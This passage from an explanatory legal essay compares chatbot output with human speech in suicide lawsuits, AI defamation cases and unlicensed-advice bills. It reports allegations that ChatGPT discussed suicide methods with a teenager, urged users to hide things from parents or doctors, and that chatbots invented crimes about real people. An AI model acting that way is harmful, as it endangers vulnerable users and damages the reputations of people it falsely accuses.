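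A later suit involves something even further from ordinary encouragement. Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon, sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. By Habib's count, the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. A philosophy teacher who told a class that good people suffer would break no law in any of the four jurisdictions. Any wrong here must lie in the repetition, the boy's condition, or other things the chatbot told him. The court may also have to decide whether California or Lebanese law applies.

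The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, makes the more specific allegation that ChatGPT steered Adam away from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The *Shamblin* plaintiffs also allege that the chatbot isolated him from other people. Few criminal statutes address such advice directly, but tort law may. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a California appeals court held that a bartender could be liable for refusing to let someone use the telephone to call the police for a man in danger. The bartender had no duty to rescue the man, but he could not block someone else's attempt. Advising a boy to keep his suicidal thoughts secret obstructs help less than blocking a call does, because he can ignore the advice. But if he follows it, his parents similarly lose their chance to help.

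The families' strongest claim is that ChatGPT gave practical help. Bloomberg Law reported that the Raines allege ChatGPT was discussing methods with Adam by January 2025 and later helped him plan his death. A person who intentionally did this could be convicted in all four jurisdictions. OpenAI could respond, as it has in the Florida State University cases, that such information is publicly available. That response would be weak in Minnesota, where the rule concerns help directed at a specific individual.

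Most of the OpenAI suits that concern suicide involve a death, but a person can be guilty of encouraging suicide under English law without one. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a suit by a North Carolina couple who say that Google's Gemini, on a school laptop, "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plan. A person who intentionally encouraged such a plan could be guilty in England even if the girl never attempted it. Massachusetts prosecutors, however, could not charge manslaughter without a death.

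### When doing nothing is a wrong

Many of the complaints are about what ChatGPT failed to do. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) describes a June 2026 suit in which a parent says the chatbot did not do enough to prevent a suicide. The Raines say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. The law firm Tyson & Mendes said that perhaps the Raines' most startling allegation is that the company could have detected such a crisis and intervened but did not.

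A stranger who ignores a suicidal message usually commits no legal wrong, because American law generally imposes no duty to rescue. A few states, including Vermont and Minnesota, require people to give reasonable help in some emergencies. Minnesota's rule applies to people at the scene, so it probably doesn't cover someone reading a message miles away.

The stranger does have a duty to act if he helped create the danger. This was part of the case against Carter, who told Roy to go back and then failed to call for help. He can also be liable if he starts to help and does it carelessly, for instance by promising to ring an ambulance and then forgetting, so that nobody else rings one. The families can use both rules against OpenAI for the chatbot's failure to interrupt, but they would first have to show that earlier outputs made Adam's situation worse or led him to rely on the chatbot instead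 of a person.

A therapist, like the doctor in the epilepsy example, has a duty from the start and must respond competently to a serious suicide risk. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court held that a psychiatrist could be liable for failing to take steps to prevent a patient's suicide, but had no duty to warn her parents. Maryland's highest court went further in *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), holding that school counsellors who learn that a pupil intends suicide must use reasonable means to prevent it, which can include warning a parent.

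The most useful precedent for OpenAI is probably *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, aged 24, killed himself after receiving counselling from pastors at his church. His parents' central complaint was that the pastors should have referred him to professionals. The California Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on counsellors who are not therapists, partly because it might discourage people from offering counsel at all. ChatGPT, like the pastors, listens to people's troubles without being a licensed therapist. But Nally was an adult, and the case was mainly about a failure to refer him. *Nally* would offer little protection to a pastor who had discussed suicide methods with a 16-year-old.

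OpenAI will therefore want a court to compare ChatGPT to a stranger or a pastor, while the families will want the comparison to be with a therapist or a school counsellor. For a minor who has repeatedly disclosed suicidal plans over several months, the school counsellor seems the fairest comparison. A counsellor also deals with minors and may know about their suicidal plans, and the comparison doesn't assume that ChatGPT was providing medical treatment. A court that follows existing precedent might still reject it, because the Maryland duty arose from the school's relationship with its pupils, and OpenAI has no such relationship with its users.

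### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It argued that a full reading of the chats showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". PC Gamer reported that OpenAI also said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

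The hundred helpline referrals would also help a human defendant as evidence against intent, because a friend who keeps recommending a helpline probably doesn't want the listener to die. They are weaker evidence of care, because they also show that the danger was apparent a hundred times. And a friend who supplied instructions at night would still have done so even if they had recommended a helpline that morning.

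Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts makes causation harder to prove, because he might have died even if the chatbot had answered differently. Courts also traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although they made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent it. But a victim's vulnerability is not in itself a defence. Roy had attempted suicide before, and the Massachusetts judges treated his fragility as part of the reason that Carter's words were so dangerous. They based their finding on causation on one moment, when he had stopped and she told him to continue. The Raines' case would be much stronger if the transcripts contained a similar moment.

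OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Futurism. OpenAI's terms prohibit using the chatbot for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's permission. Edelson replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

The misuse defence has no real counterpart for a human speaker. A therapist could not escape a malpractice claim by pointing to a clinic rule against being suicidal. Misuse is a defence for the maker of a product, such as a ladder that somebody uses as a bridge, and it generally works only if the maker could not have foreseen the misuse. A company that monitors chats for mentions of suicide has evidently foreseen that people will mention it. The defence is also in some tension with OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University suits that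 ChatGPT is not a product, although defendants may plead alternative defences. OpenAI's reliance on the limitation-of-liability clause in its terms looks weaker still for a 16-year-old, since California generally allows minors, or their heirs if they die, to cancel contracts the minors made.

### Where the suits stand

As of early December 2026, no court was reported to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother's suit over her son's death, was settled. Rulings in the California cases against OpenAI have mostly concerned where and how the cases should proceed. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate twelve of them and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The proceeding,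 ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, concerns allegations that GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, was a defective product, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. No trial date has been reported.

The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, is suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, while her estate has a suit in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case in April 2026. According to Courthouse News, he accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. His ruling concerned the overlap between the two cases and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

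On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The harms they cite include promoting suicide, assisting with it and failing to discourage it. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also accuses ChatGPT of sometimes discouraging teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits the same day, including Habib's, and expect them to join the coordinated proceeding.

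The states have chosen a legal theory that largely avoids the human-speaker test. The statements they call unlawful are OpenAI's own claims about safety, so no one has to imagine a human speaker or attribute intent to a chatbot. A state can also generally prove deception without proving that it caused a particular death. The states can use the chats as evidence that the safety claims were false, including chats in which a stranger would have done nothing wrong by saying the same things.

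## Defamation

Unlike the eight states' complaints about what OpenAI said of its own product, a defamation case involves a false statement about someone else, who may never have used the chatbot or seen its warnings. Lawyers call written defamation libel and spoken defamation slander, but most of the rules are the same.

### The elements, for a neighbour and for a chatbot

An American plaintiff generally has to prove five elements:

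1. The defendant made a false statement of fact that would damage a reputation.
2. The statement was about the plaintiff, whom the audience could identify.
3. Somebody other than the plaintiff received it.
4. The defendant was at fault, to the degree that the law requires.
5. The plaintiff suffered harm, or the law presumes it.

The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person generally has to prove only negligence, while public officials and public figures must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This higher level of fault is called "actual malice", although it does not require spite. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court explained that a speaker is reckless only if they had serious doubts about the statement's truth, so failing to check it is not enough. Plaintiffs must prove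 actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require.

Suppose a woman keeps the accounts for a youth soccer league in Ohio. A neighbour makes up a story that she embezzled $40,000 from the league and tells it to one of the parents. Now suppose the parent instead asks a chatbot about the league and reads the same accusation in its answer.

| Element | The neighbour | The chatbot |
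|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | False, and the parent would probably take it as fact | Just as false, but a court may ask whether the parent should have taken it as fact |
| Identifiable person | He names her | The answer names her, though the model may have confused her with somebody else |
| Communication | One parent hears it | One user reads it |
| Fault | He knows he invented it | Nobody at the company has heard of her |
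| Harm | Many states presume it when the accusation is of a serious crime | The same presumption may apply, but she may never learn who else got the answer |

Whether the sentence is false depends on the league's accounts, not on who or what produced it. The communication requirement is just as easy to apply to AI output. As the law professor Eugene Volokh (2024) explains in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, an AI summary counts as published even if only one reader receives it. English law is more demanding because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to the plaintiff's reputation. Tedone (2026) points out in *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us* that this would be hard to show if only one person saw the answer and did not believe it.

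Whether a reader takes the words as fact is more contentious. Some scholars, including Dan Burk, doubt that a model's text means anything. Volokh replies that libel law depends on how a statement would appear to an average reader, and that AI companies encourage readers to trust their chatbots. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's high scores on bar exams, so it can't easily argue in a libel case that the answers are nonsense.

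Fault is the hardest element to transfer. A person who invents an embezzlement knows it is made up, and courts treat fabrication as strong evidence of actual malice. The chatbot's answer is also made up, but the imagined speaker could be either a liar or someone who sincerely misremembers a news story and attaches the wrong name to it. The liar would meet even the actual-malice standard, while the other speaker might be negligent at most. As with the epilepsy tablets, the transcript doesn't show which speaker to imagine.

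### Walters v. OpenAI

The first major American ruling on this question also concerned an invented embezzlement. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court granted the company summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, for three independent reasons.

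The court began with defamatory meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could understand it as describing "actual facts about the plaintiff". The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, had received repeated warnings about errors, and knew that this version's training data ended before the lawsuit began.

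Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes generate false information. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could protect the company. She classed Walters as a public figure, partly because of his large radio audience, so he also needed to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut him.

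Finally, Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. He couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and the judge also rejected presumed damages.

A person in OpenAI's place might not have won on all three grounds. Suppose Riehl had telephoned a paralegal who often gets cases wrong, says so at the start of every call, and had told Riehl that he hadn't seen this complaint. If the paralegal had then said that the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement, he would still have won on damages, because Walters lost nothing.

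The paralegal could be worse off than OpenAI on fault. If he invented the accusation, he knew it was false. If he sincerely confused two cases, his warning that he is often wrong could count against him, because it would be harder for him to claim that he had no reason to check. He could still argue, as OpenAI did, that knowing you make mistakes is different from doubting a particular statement.

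His warning alone would also be a poor defence on the question of what his words meant. Volokh, writing before the Georgia ruling, argues that it could still be libel to say that you may be misremembering but recall that Mary Johnson was convicted of embezzlement. A newspaper can't protect itself with a front-page notice that its stories may be inaccurate, and a person who passes on a damaging rumour is generally liable even if he calls it a rumour. Labelling the text as fiction helps much more, but few companies want to describe their chatbots' answers that way.

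But Riehl had more than a disclaimer to go on. He had caught ChatGPT inventing things before, and he had reason to think it couldn't have read the complaint. A person speaking to such a sceptical listener could reasonably argue that nobody in his position would take the words as fact. That argument would fail if the paralegal told the same story to a stranger. *Walters* is therefore defensible as a ruling about Riehl, but if courts extend it to anyone who has seen a standard warning, chatbot output will have a defence that human speech lacks.

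Goldman similarly observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this type are pointless. He also questions the court's reliance on industry standards, because a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets its own. According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, the outcome has the benefit of giving AI companies a reason to be open about their products' flaws. But the warnings go to users, and as Volokh notes, a user who accepts a chatbot's terms can't waive the rights of the person it defames. Tedone adds that readers may pay less attention to disclaimers as chatbots become more accurate and people rely on them at work.

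### Readers who believed it

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much better evidence than Walters had. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Some customers said that, according to Google, the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reported that the false claims appeared in AI-generated results at the top of the page, and that Google's search box suggested a settlement when executives typed the company's name. The executives tried to correct the results with Google's tools but failed.

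The company sued in state court on 11 March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* counted the case among at least six American defamation suits over AI in two years. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, four of the company's officers later joined as plaintiffs, and Google moved the case to federal court. The plaintiffs allege that Google's AI cited many sources for its claims but that none supported the story about a lawsuit. No ruling on Google's liability has been reported.

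If the allegations are true, customers cancelled contracts because of the statements, so Google could hardly argue that no reasonable reader would take them as fact. The cancellations would also be evidence of harm. Fault is likely to be the main dispute. Wolf River will probably need to prove only negligence if the court treats it as a private business. Its failed attempts to correct the results would help, but it would still need the sort of evidence about reasonable precautions that Walters did not produce.

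Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, faces the higher standard. He first sued Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August, before any court decided whether it had defamed him, and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

Starbuck sued Google for $15 million on 22 October 2025. Google responded that his claims mostly concerned errors by Bard, its earlier chatbot, that it had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Bard had allegedly offered arguments for executing Starbuck and linked him to a white supremacist, Claims Journal (2026) reported. But the 22 outputs for which he seeks damages date from August to October 2025. They include false claims that he committed rape and stalking, had a criminal conviction,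 and abused an ex-wife who does not exist.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had raised three arguments, about publication, actual malice and damages, and had assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output can be defamatory. None of the three arguments relied on Section 230. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, has said it is no defence for text that ChatGPT creates, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*.

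Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, whereas nothing before her showed what Google's warnings said or which users had seen them. She added that under Delaware law it is enough that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, even without proof that the recipient believed it.

A company has no mind of its own, so Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people at Google responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. His best evidence may be two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 outputs. Nobody has shown the court their contents. Google objected that its lawyers are not the engineers who control the AI, but Adams declined to assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the AI's output.

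Starbuck's other evidence looks much weaker. Google's AI allegedly generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly makes things up. A language model doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, so the figure may well be made up too. Adams accepted it only because the test a Delaware judge must apply at this stage is whether an allegation is possible rather than probable.

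The ruling lets Starbuck seek evidence from inside Google, but it does not reliably predict who will win. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, but lost the case 16 months later.

### Germany's rule without fault

German courts have moved faster, partly because a plaintiff there can get an injunction without proving fault. The court asks whether the defendant made an unlawful statement and whether it may do so again. The defendant generally has to show that a damaging statement is true.

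In August 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denies receiving any state money. The Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) prohibited xAI from repeating the claim and set a fine of up to €250,000 for doing so. The judges held that users would take Grok's posts as fact, especially since Grok describes its answers as fact-based, and that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on Grok's account. The decision is short, and the judges did not have to address a serious defence because xAI had offered nothing to show that the claim was true.

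Google resisted more strongly in Munich. A publishing group found that when someone searched for its online shop by name, Google suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, the German for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. It began with "Yes", said that the shop was known for dubious business practices, and advised customers what to do. The AI had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies, though none of the linked pages connected them.

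On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted an injunction against most of the statements. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that a search engine has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. The court held that the Overview was Google's own statement, because it organised the material in its own words and included claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court also found that if Google were not responsible, there would be a gap in the publisher's protection, because the publisher could not sue the linked websites for statements they had never published.

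The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, where a headline that is complete in itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. They added that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. On this point the court treated Google as it would treat a newspaper, a result close to Volokh's account of American libel law.

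On free speech, however, the judges gave Google less protection than a person might have received. They classed some of the statements as opinions, which German courts must weigh against the victim's rights. They reasoned that an opinion generated by an algorithm was not anyone's conviction, so Google's interest in expressing it counted for less. This approach is compatible with the human-speaker test as a floor but conflicts with full parity.

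The judgment may be overturned. Google told Xpert.Digital that it disagreed and planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court refused to hold Google responsible for AI Overviews that directed shoppers to cheap imitations of a company's perfumes. The law firm Grünecker sees markedly different views of a search engine's role in the two rulings, and warns that the Munich approach could encourage companies to remove too much (*AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). SKW Schwarz, another law firm, finds the rulings easier to reconcile, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and the Overviews there largely matched the search results (*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged*, 2026). That reading is more persuasive, since the worst statements in the Munich case had no source.

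English libel law also generally does not require fault. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a newspaper had published a comic sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The writer said he had invented the name, but a real barrister called Artemus Jones sued and won £1,750. Modern law gives publishers more defences, but a model does something very similar when it accidentally attaches a crime to a real person's name.

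Canadian libel law usually presumes fault too, which could help Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler who is suing Google in Canada. The OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) reports that he sued after an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender and he lost a concert.

### Liability after notice

American courts can't drop the fault requirement, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern. Volokh proposes to find fault in the company's response to a complaint. Nobody at the company knows that its chatbot calls the soccer treasurer an embezzler until she writes to tell them. If the company then fails to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from generating that falsehood, and the chatbot generates it again, Volokh thinks a court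 could find actual malice.

This works well for Wolf River, which complained about one specific falsehood, but less well for someone in Starbuck's position, because the outputs he lists contain many different accusations, from lying about military service to shooting a man in the leg. Google wouldn't know from a letter about one accusation that the next was coming. He could answer that Google should expect more after enough invented crimes, but knowing that a model is unreliable about a man is not quite the same as knowing that a particular statement is false.

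The proposal also does nothing about the first answer, and the treasurer may already have lost her position because of it. She might never learn of that answer, since each user sees a separate reply. And a company that fears liability after every complaint may block true statements as well as false ones. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had said that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to print his name. That protected Hood from the libel, but it also prevented ChatGPT from saying that he had exposed the bribery or discussing other people called Brian Hood.

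An embezzler could exploit such a rule by complaining about an accurate answer. The company would then have to investigate, or remove the answer to be safe. The Munich judges thought investigating was realistic for AI Overviews, because Google can compare each Overview with the pages it cites. Answers from a chatbot that cites no sources are harder to check.

### Defamation as a design defect

Nina Brown's *Bots Behaving Badly* also starts from the problem that neither a chatbot nor its developers will usually have the required state of mind. She suggests treating a defamatory chatbot as a defective product, either in a separate kind of claim or as a way to measure fault in an ordinary defamation case. A court would then examine how the company built the chatbot. According to Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell, Brown's examples of possible defects include training data full of falsehoods,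 a preference for sensational answers over accurate ones, and a failure to test the system.

Unlike liability after notice, this approach could cover the first false answer. It would also address the gap in Walters's evidence on negligence. He could have identified a safer design that OpenAI had failed to adopt, instead of arguing that nobody should release a chatbot that makes mistakes. Volokh accepts a similar argument for private plaintiffs, who need to prove only negligence. But a plaintiff would need experts to say what the alternative would have cost and how many errors it would have prevented, and the soccer treasurer may not be able to afford those experts.

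Kaminski's main doubt is about the First Amendment. In *Counterman*, the 2023 case on threats, the Supreme Court rejected a purely objective standard because it might deter lawful speech near the legal limit. A product-liability claim could similarly get around the actual-malice rule by letting a senator win damages for a bad design without proving that anyone knew the statement was false. Kaminski thinks the Court's reasoning may leave some room for Brown's approach, but wishes Brown had addressed the problem.

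The objection is strong for public figures such as Starbuck but much weaker for the treasurer. She already needs to prove only negligence, and Brown's questions would help a jury decide whether the company was negligent. Brown's proposal is therefore more promising as a way to assess negligence than as a replacement for defamation law.

### When the falsehood comes back

Suppose the company corrects the answer about the treasurer, and a month later the chatbot calls her an embezzler again. If the neighbour repeated the accusation after seeing the league's audited accounts, the case against him would be simple, because repeating a libel counts as a new publication and he would now know that it was false.

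The chatbot's second answer is also a new publication, and American courts assess actual malice at the time of publication. If a newspaper prints a false story and receives a letter correcting it the next day, the letter cannot prove what the editor knew when the story ran. But a chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so a letter can be evidence of what the company knew when later answers were published. The dates of Starbuck's letters are therefore important.

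The comparison with the neighbour is less convincing on knowledge. He remembers the accounts and chooses to lie. The model may repeat the accusation because the correction never reached it, or because a slightly different question gets past a filter. The people who know the truth did not write the second answer, and the system that wrote it may have no record of the first. A closer human comparison is an editor who learns that a columnist has invented a crime and keeps printing his columns unchecked. The editor doesn't write the next libel, but he can foresee it and could prevent it. If he checks every column and one falsehood still gets through, he looks careless at worst, which is why Volokh's proposal makes liability depend on whether the company took reasonable steps.

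The Munich judges granted the injunction even though, by the time of the hearing, Google's Overviews no longer contained the disputed text and some even warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. They did so because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the statements. German courts usually demand such an undertaking from people too, since someone who has broken the law once may do so again. A person can keep that promise by staying silent about the publisher, but Google has to control a system whose answers vary. If the old text returns, fault will matter after all, because a German court can fine a company for breaching an injunction only if the company was to blame.

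## Medical and legal advice without a licence

Truth is a defence to a libel claim, but not to a charge of unauthorised practice. Suppose a tenant in New York falls behind on her rent and her landlord sues to evict her. Her neighbour, a retired bus driver who has read a lot about housing law, looks through her papers and tells her, "He had to give you 14 days' written notice and he gave you nine, so ask the judge to dismiss the case." A good lawyer might give her the same advice and charge for it, but the neighbour may have broken the law by giving it without a licence.

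In the suicide and defamation cases, the verdict depends largely on the speaker's words and state of mind, but in a licensing case it depends mainly on whether the speaker has a licence. Choosing the imagined speaker therefore almost decides the result. The sentence about the notice passes the human-speaker test if a lawyer says it, but it probably fails if the neighbour does, as would any other advice he gave about her case, good or bad. A chatbot has no licence, so the neighbour is the natural comparison.

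Cases about unlicensed advice also seldom require proof of a guilty state of mind, so the machine's lack of intent matters much less here than in the Florida shooting case.

### Information, advice and false credentials

If the neighbour had said only that New York landlords must give 14 days' notice before suing over unpaid rent, he would have been giving general information, which anyone may do. He arguably began to practise law when he applied the rule to her papers and told her what to ask for. Claiming to be a lawyer would have been a separate wrong, even if he had given her no advice.

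American courts have long protected general information in books, even when the author has no licence. In 1967 New York's highest court refused to stop Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, from selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller full of legal forms. Dacey had written for the general public and had no relationship with any particular reader.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the mushroom case, the court held that Putnam had no duty to check the encyclopedia, which it had neither written nor edited, even though the information was dangerously wrong. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges distinguished them because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, whereas a book on how to use a compass consists of ideas. A publisher may therefore owe readers nothing for false information, even though a state can punish an unlicensed adviser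 whose advice was correct.

A chatbot's explanation of how epilepsy drugs work resembles an encyclopedia entry, but a schedule of doses for one patient is more like a navigation chart, because the patient will probably just follow it. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who had died that February, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They also say that it advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reported. A doctor would normally taper such a drug too, which might help OpenAI against a claim of carelessness but not one of unlicensed practice.

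Other advice is harder to classify. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). A friend who says "it's probably nothing" is not usually practising medicine, but one who says it after working through a list of symptoms comes much closer to making a diagnosis.

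Judges had to decide whether legal software amounted to practising law long before ChatGPT. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms based on users' answers to questions, was practising law. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ruling.

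### New York's two versions of a ban

New York bill S7263 is the clearest attempt to turn the human-speaker test into a licensing rule. It covers law and more than a dozen other professions, including medicine, nursing and architecture. The original version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have banned a wide range of answers. In May 2026 the Senate replaced it with a much narrower version.

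| Clause | Original text, April 2025 | Amended text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The "proprietor", expressly including government bodies | The "operator", with no mention of government bodies |
| Forbidden conduct | Permitting a chatbot to give "any substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would be a licensing crime or unauthorised legal practice if a natural person did it | Knowingly permitting a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be such a crime or breach if a natural person did it |
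| Knowledge | No requirement | The operator must act "knowingly", but the law deems it to know that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise |
| Users who get round the rules | No exception | No liability if the impersonation results from a user intentionally circumventing the terms of service or safeguards |
| Disclaimers | Telling users that the chatbot is not human does not remove liability | The same |
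| Enforcement | Anyone may sue for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful | The attorney general may seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| Developers that license a chatbot to another company | Exempt | Exempt |

Both versions compare the chatbot with a natural person. Under the original text, a company whose chatbot told the tenant to ask for a dismissal could be liable even if the advice was right. The amended text makes the same answer lawful unless the chatbot poses as a lawyer.

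The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, had described it in the narrower way before it was amended. In a March statement, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she wrote that a person who impersonates a doctor and gives harmful advice would be criminally liable, and that the same standard should apply to chatbots. She added that users could still get general information and advice if the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional. The bill's original text contained no such limit. New York treats diagnosing a disease as practising medicine, whether or not the person claims to be a doctor.

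Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis and runs an AI company, made this objection a week later in *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). He argued that the bill was titled as a law against impersonation, but its main clause restricted speech far more broadly. He also complained that the bill defined neither "substantive response" nor "permit", so a company could not tell whether it would be liable for every output or only for those it knew about. He predicted that companies would disable useful features to be safe, and that people without lawyers would suffer most. He also objected that the bill applied the same rule to tools for lawyers as to chatbots for the public.

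Roberts also attacked the human-speaker test. New York's ban on unauthorised legal practice applies to "any natural person", so a court would have to ask whether the output would break the ban if the chatbot were a natural person. He called this a legal fiction and an unworkable framework. That goes too far, because judges already reason about imaginary people when they ask what a reasonable person would have done, and S7263 at least specifies that the imagined person has no licence. The main problem with the original text is that chatbot output would so often have broken the ban under this test.

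Roberts also wrote that the bill exempted the makers of models such as ChatGPT, but OpenAI operates ChatGPT itself and so would have been a proprietor. The exemption would have protected OpenAI only when another company built a chatbot on its model. That company would then have been liable despite having less control over the model, and the amendment did not change this.

The amended text is close to what Roberts recommended, a narrow law against false claims of licensure. It also drops a right that Gonzalez had promised in March, when she said that a person who got bad advice from a fake doctor should be able to seek damages. Only the attorney general could now enforce the new law, although an injured user might still sue for negligence or fraud.

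The deemed-knowledge clause prevents an operator from arguing that it thought its chatbot could lawfully practise medicine, but it doesn't deem the operator to know what the chatbot is telling users. The attorney general would apparently still have to prove that the operator knew about the impersonation and permitted it. That should be easy if a company keeps promoting a character labelled as a psychiatrist, but it would be much harder if a general-purpose chatbot invented a licence number once.

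According to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, four days after the identical Assembly bill, A06545, reached its third reading. LegiScan shows no later action. New York's two-year legislative session ends with the year, so if neither house acts in December, Gonzalez will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

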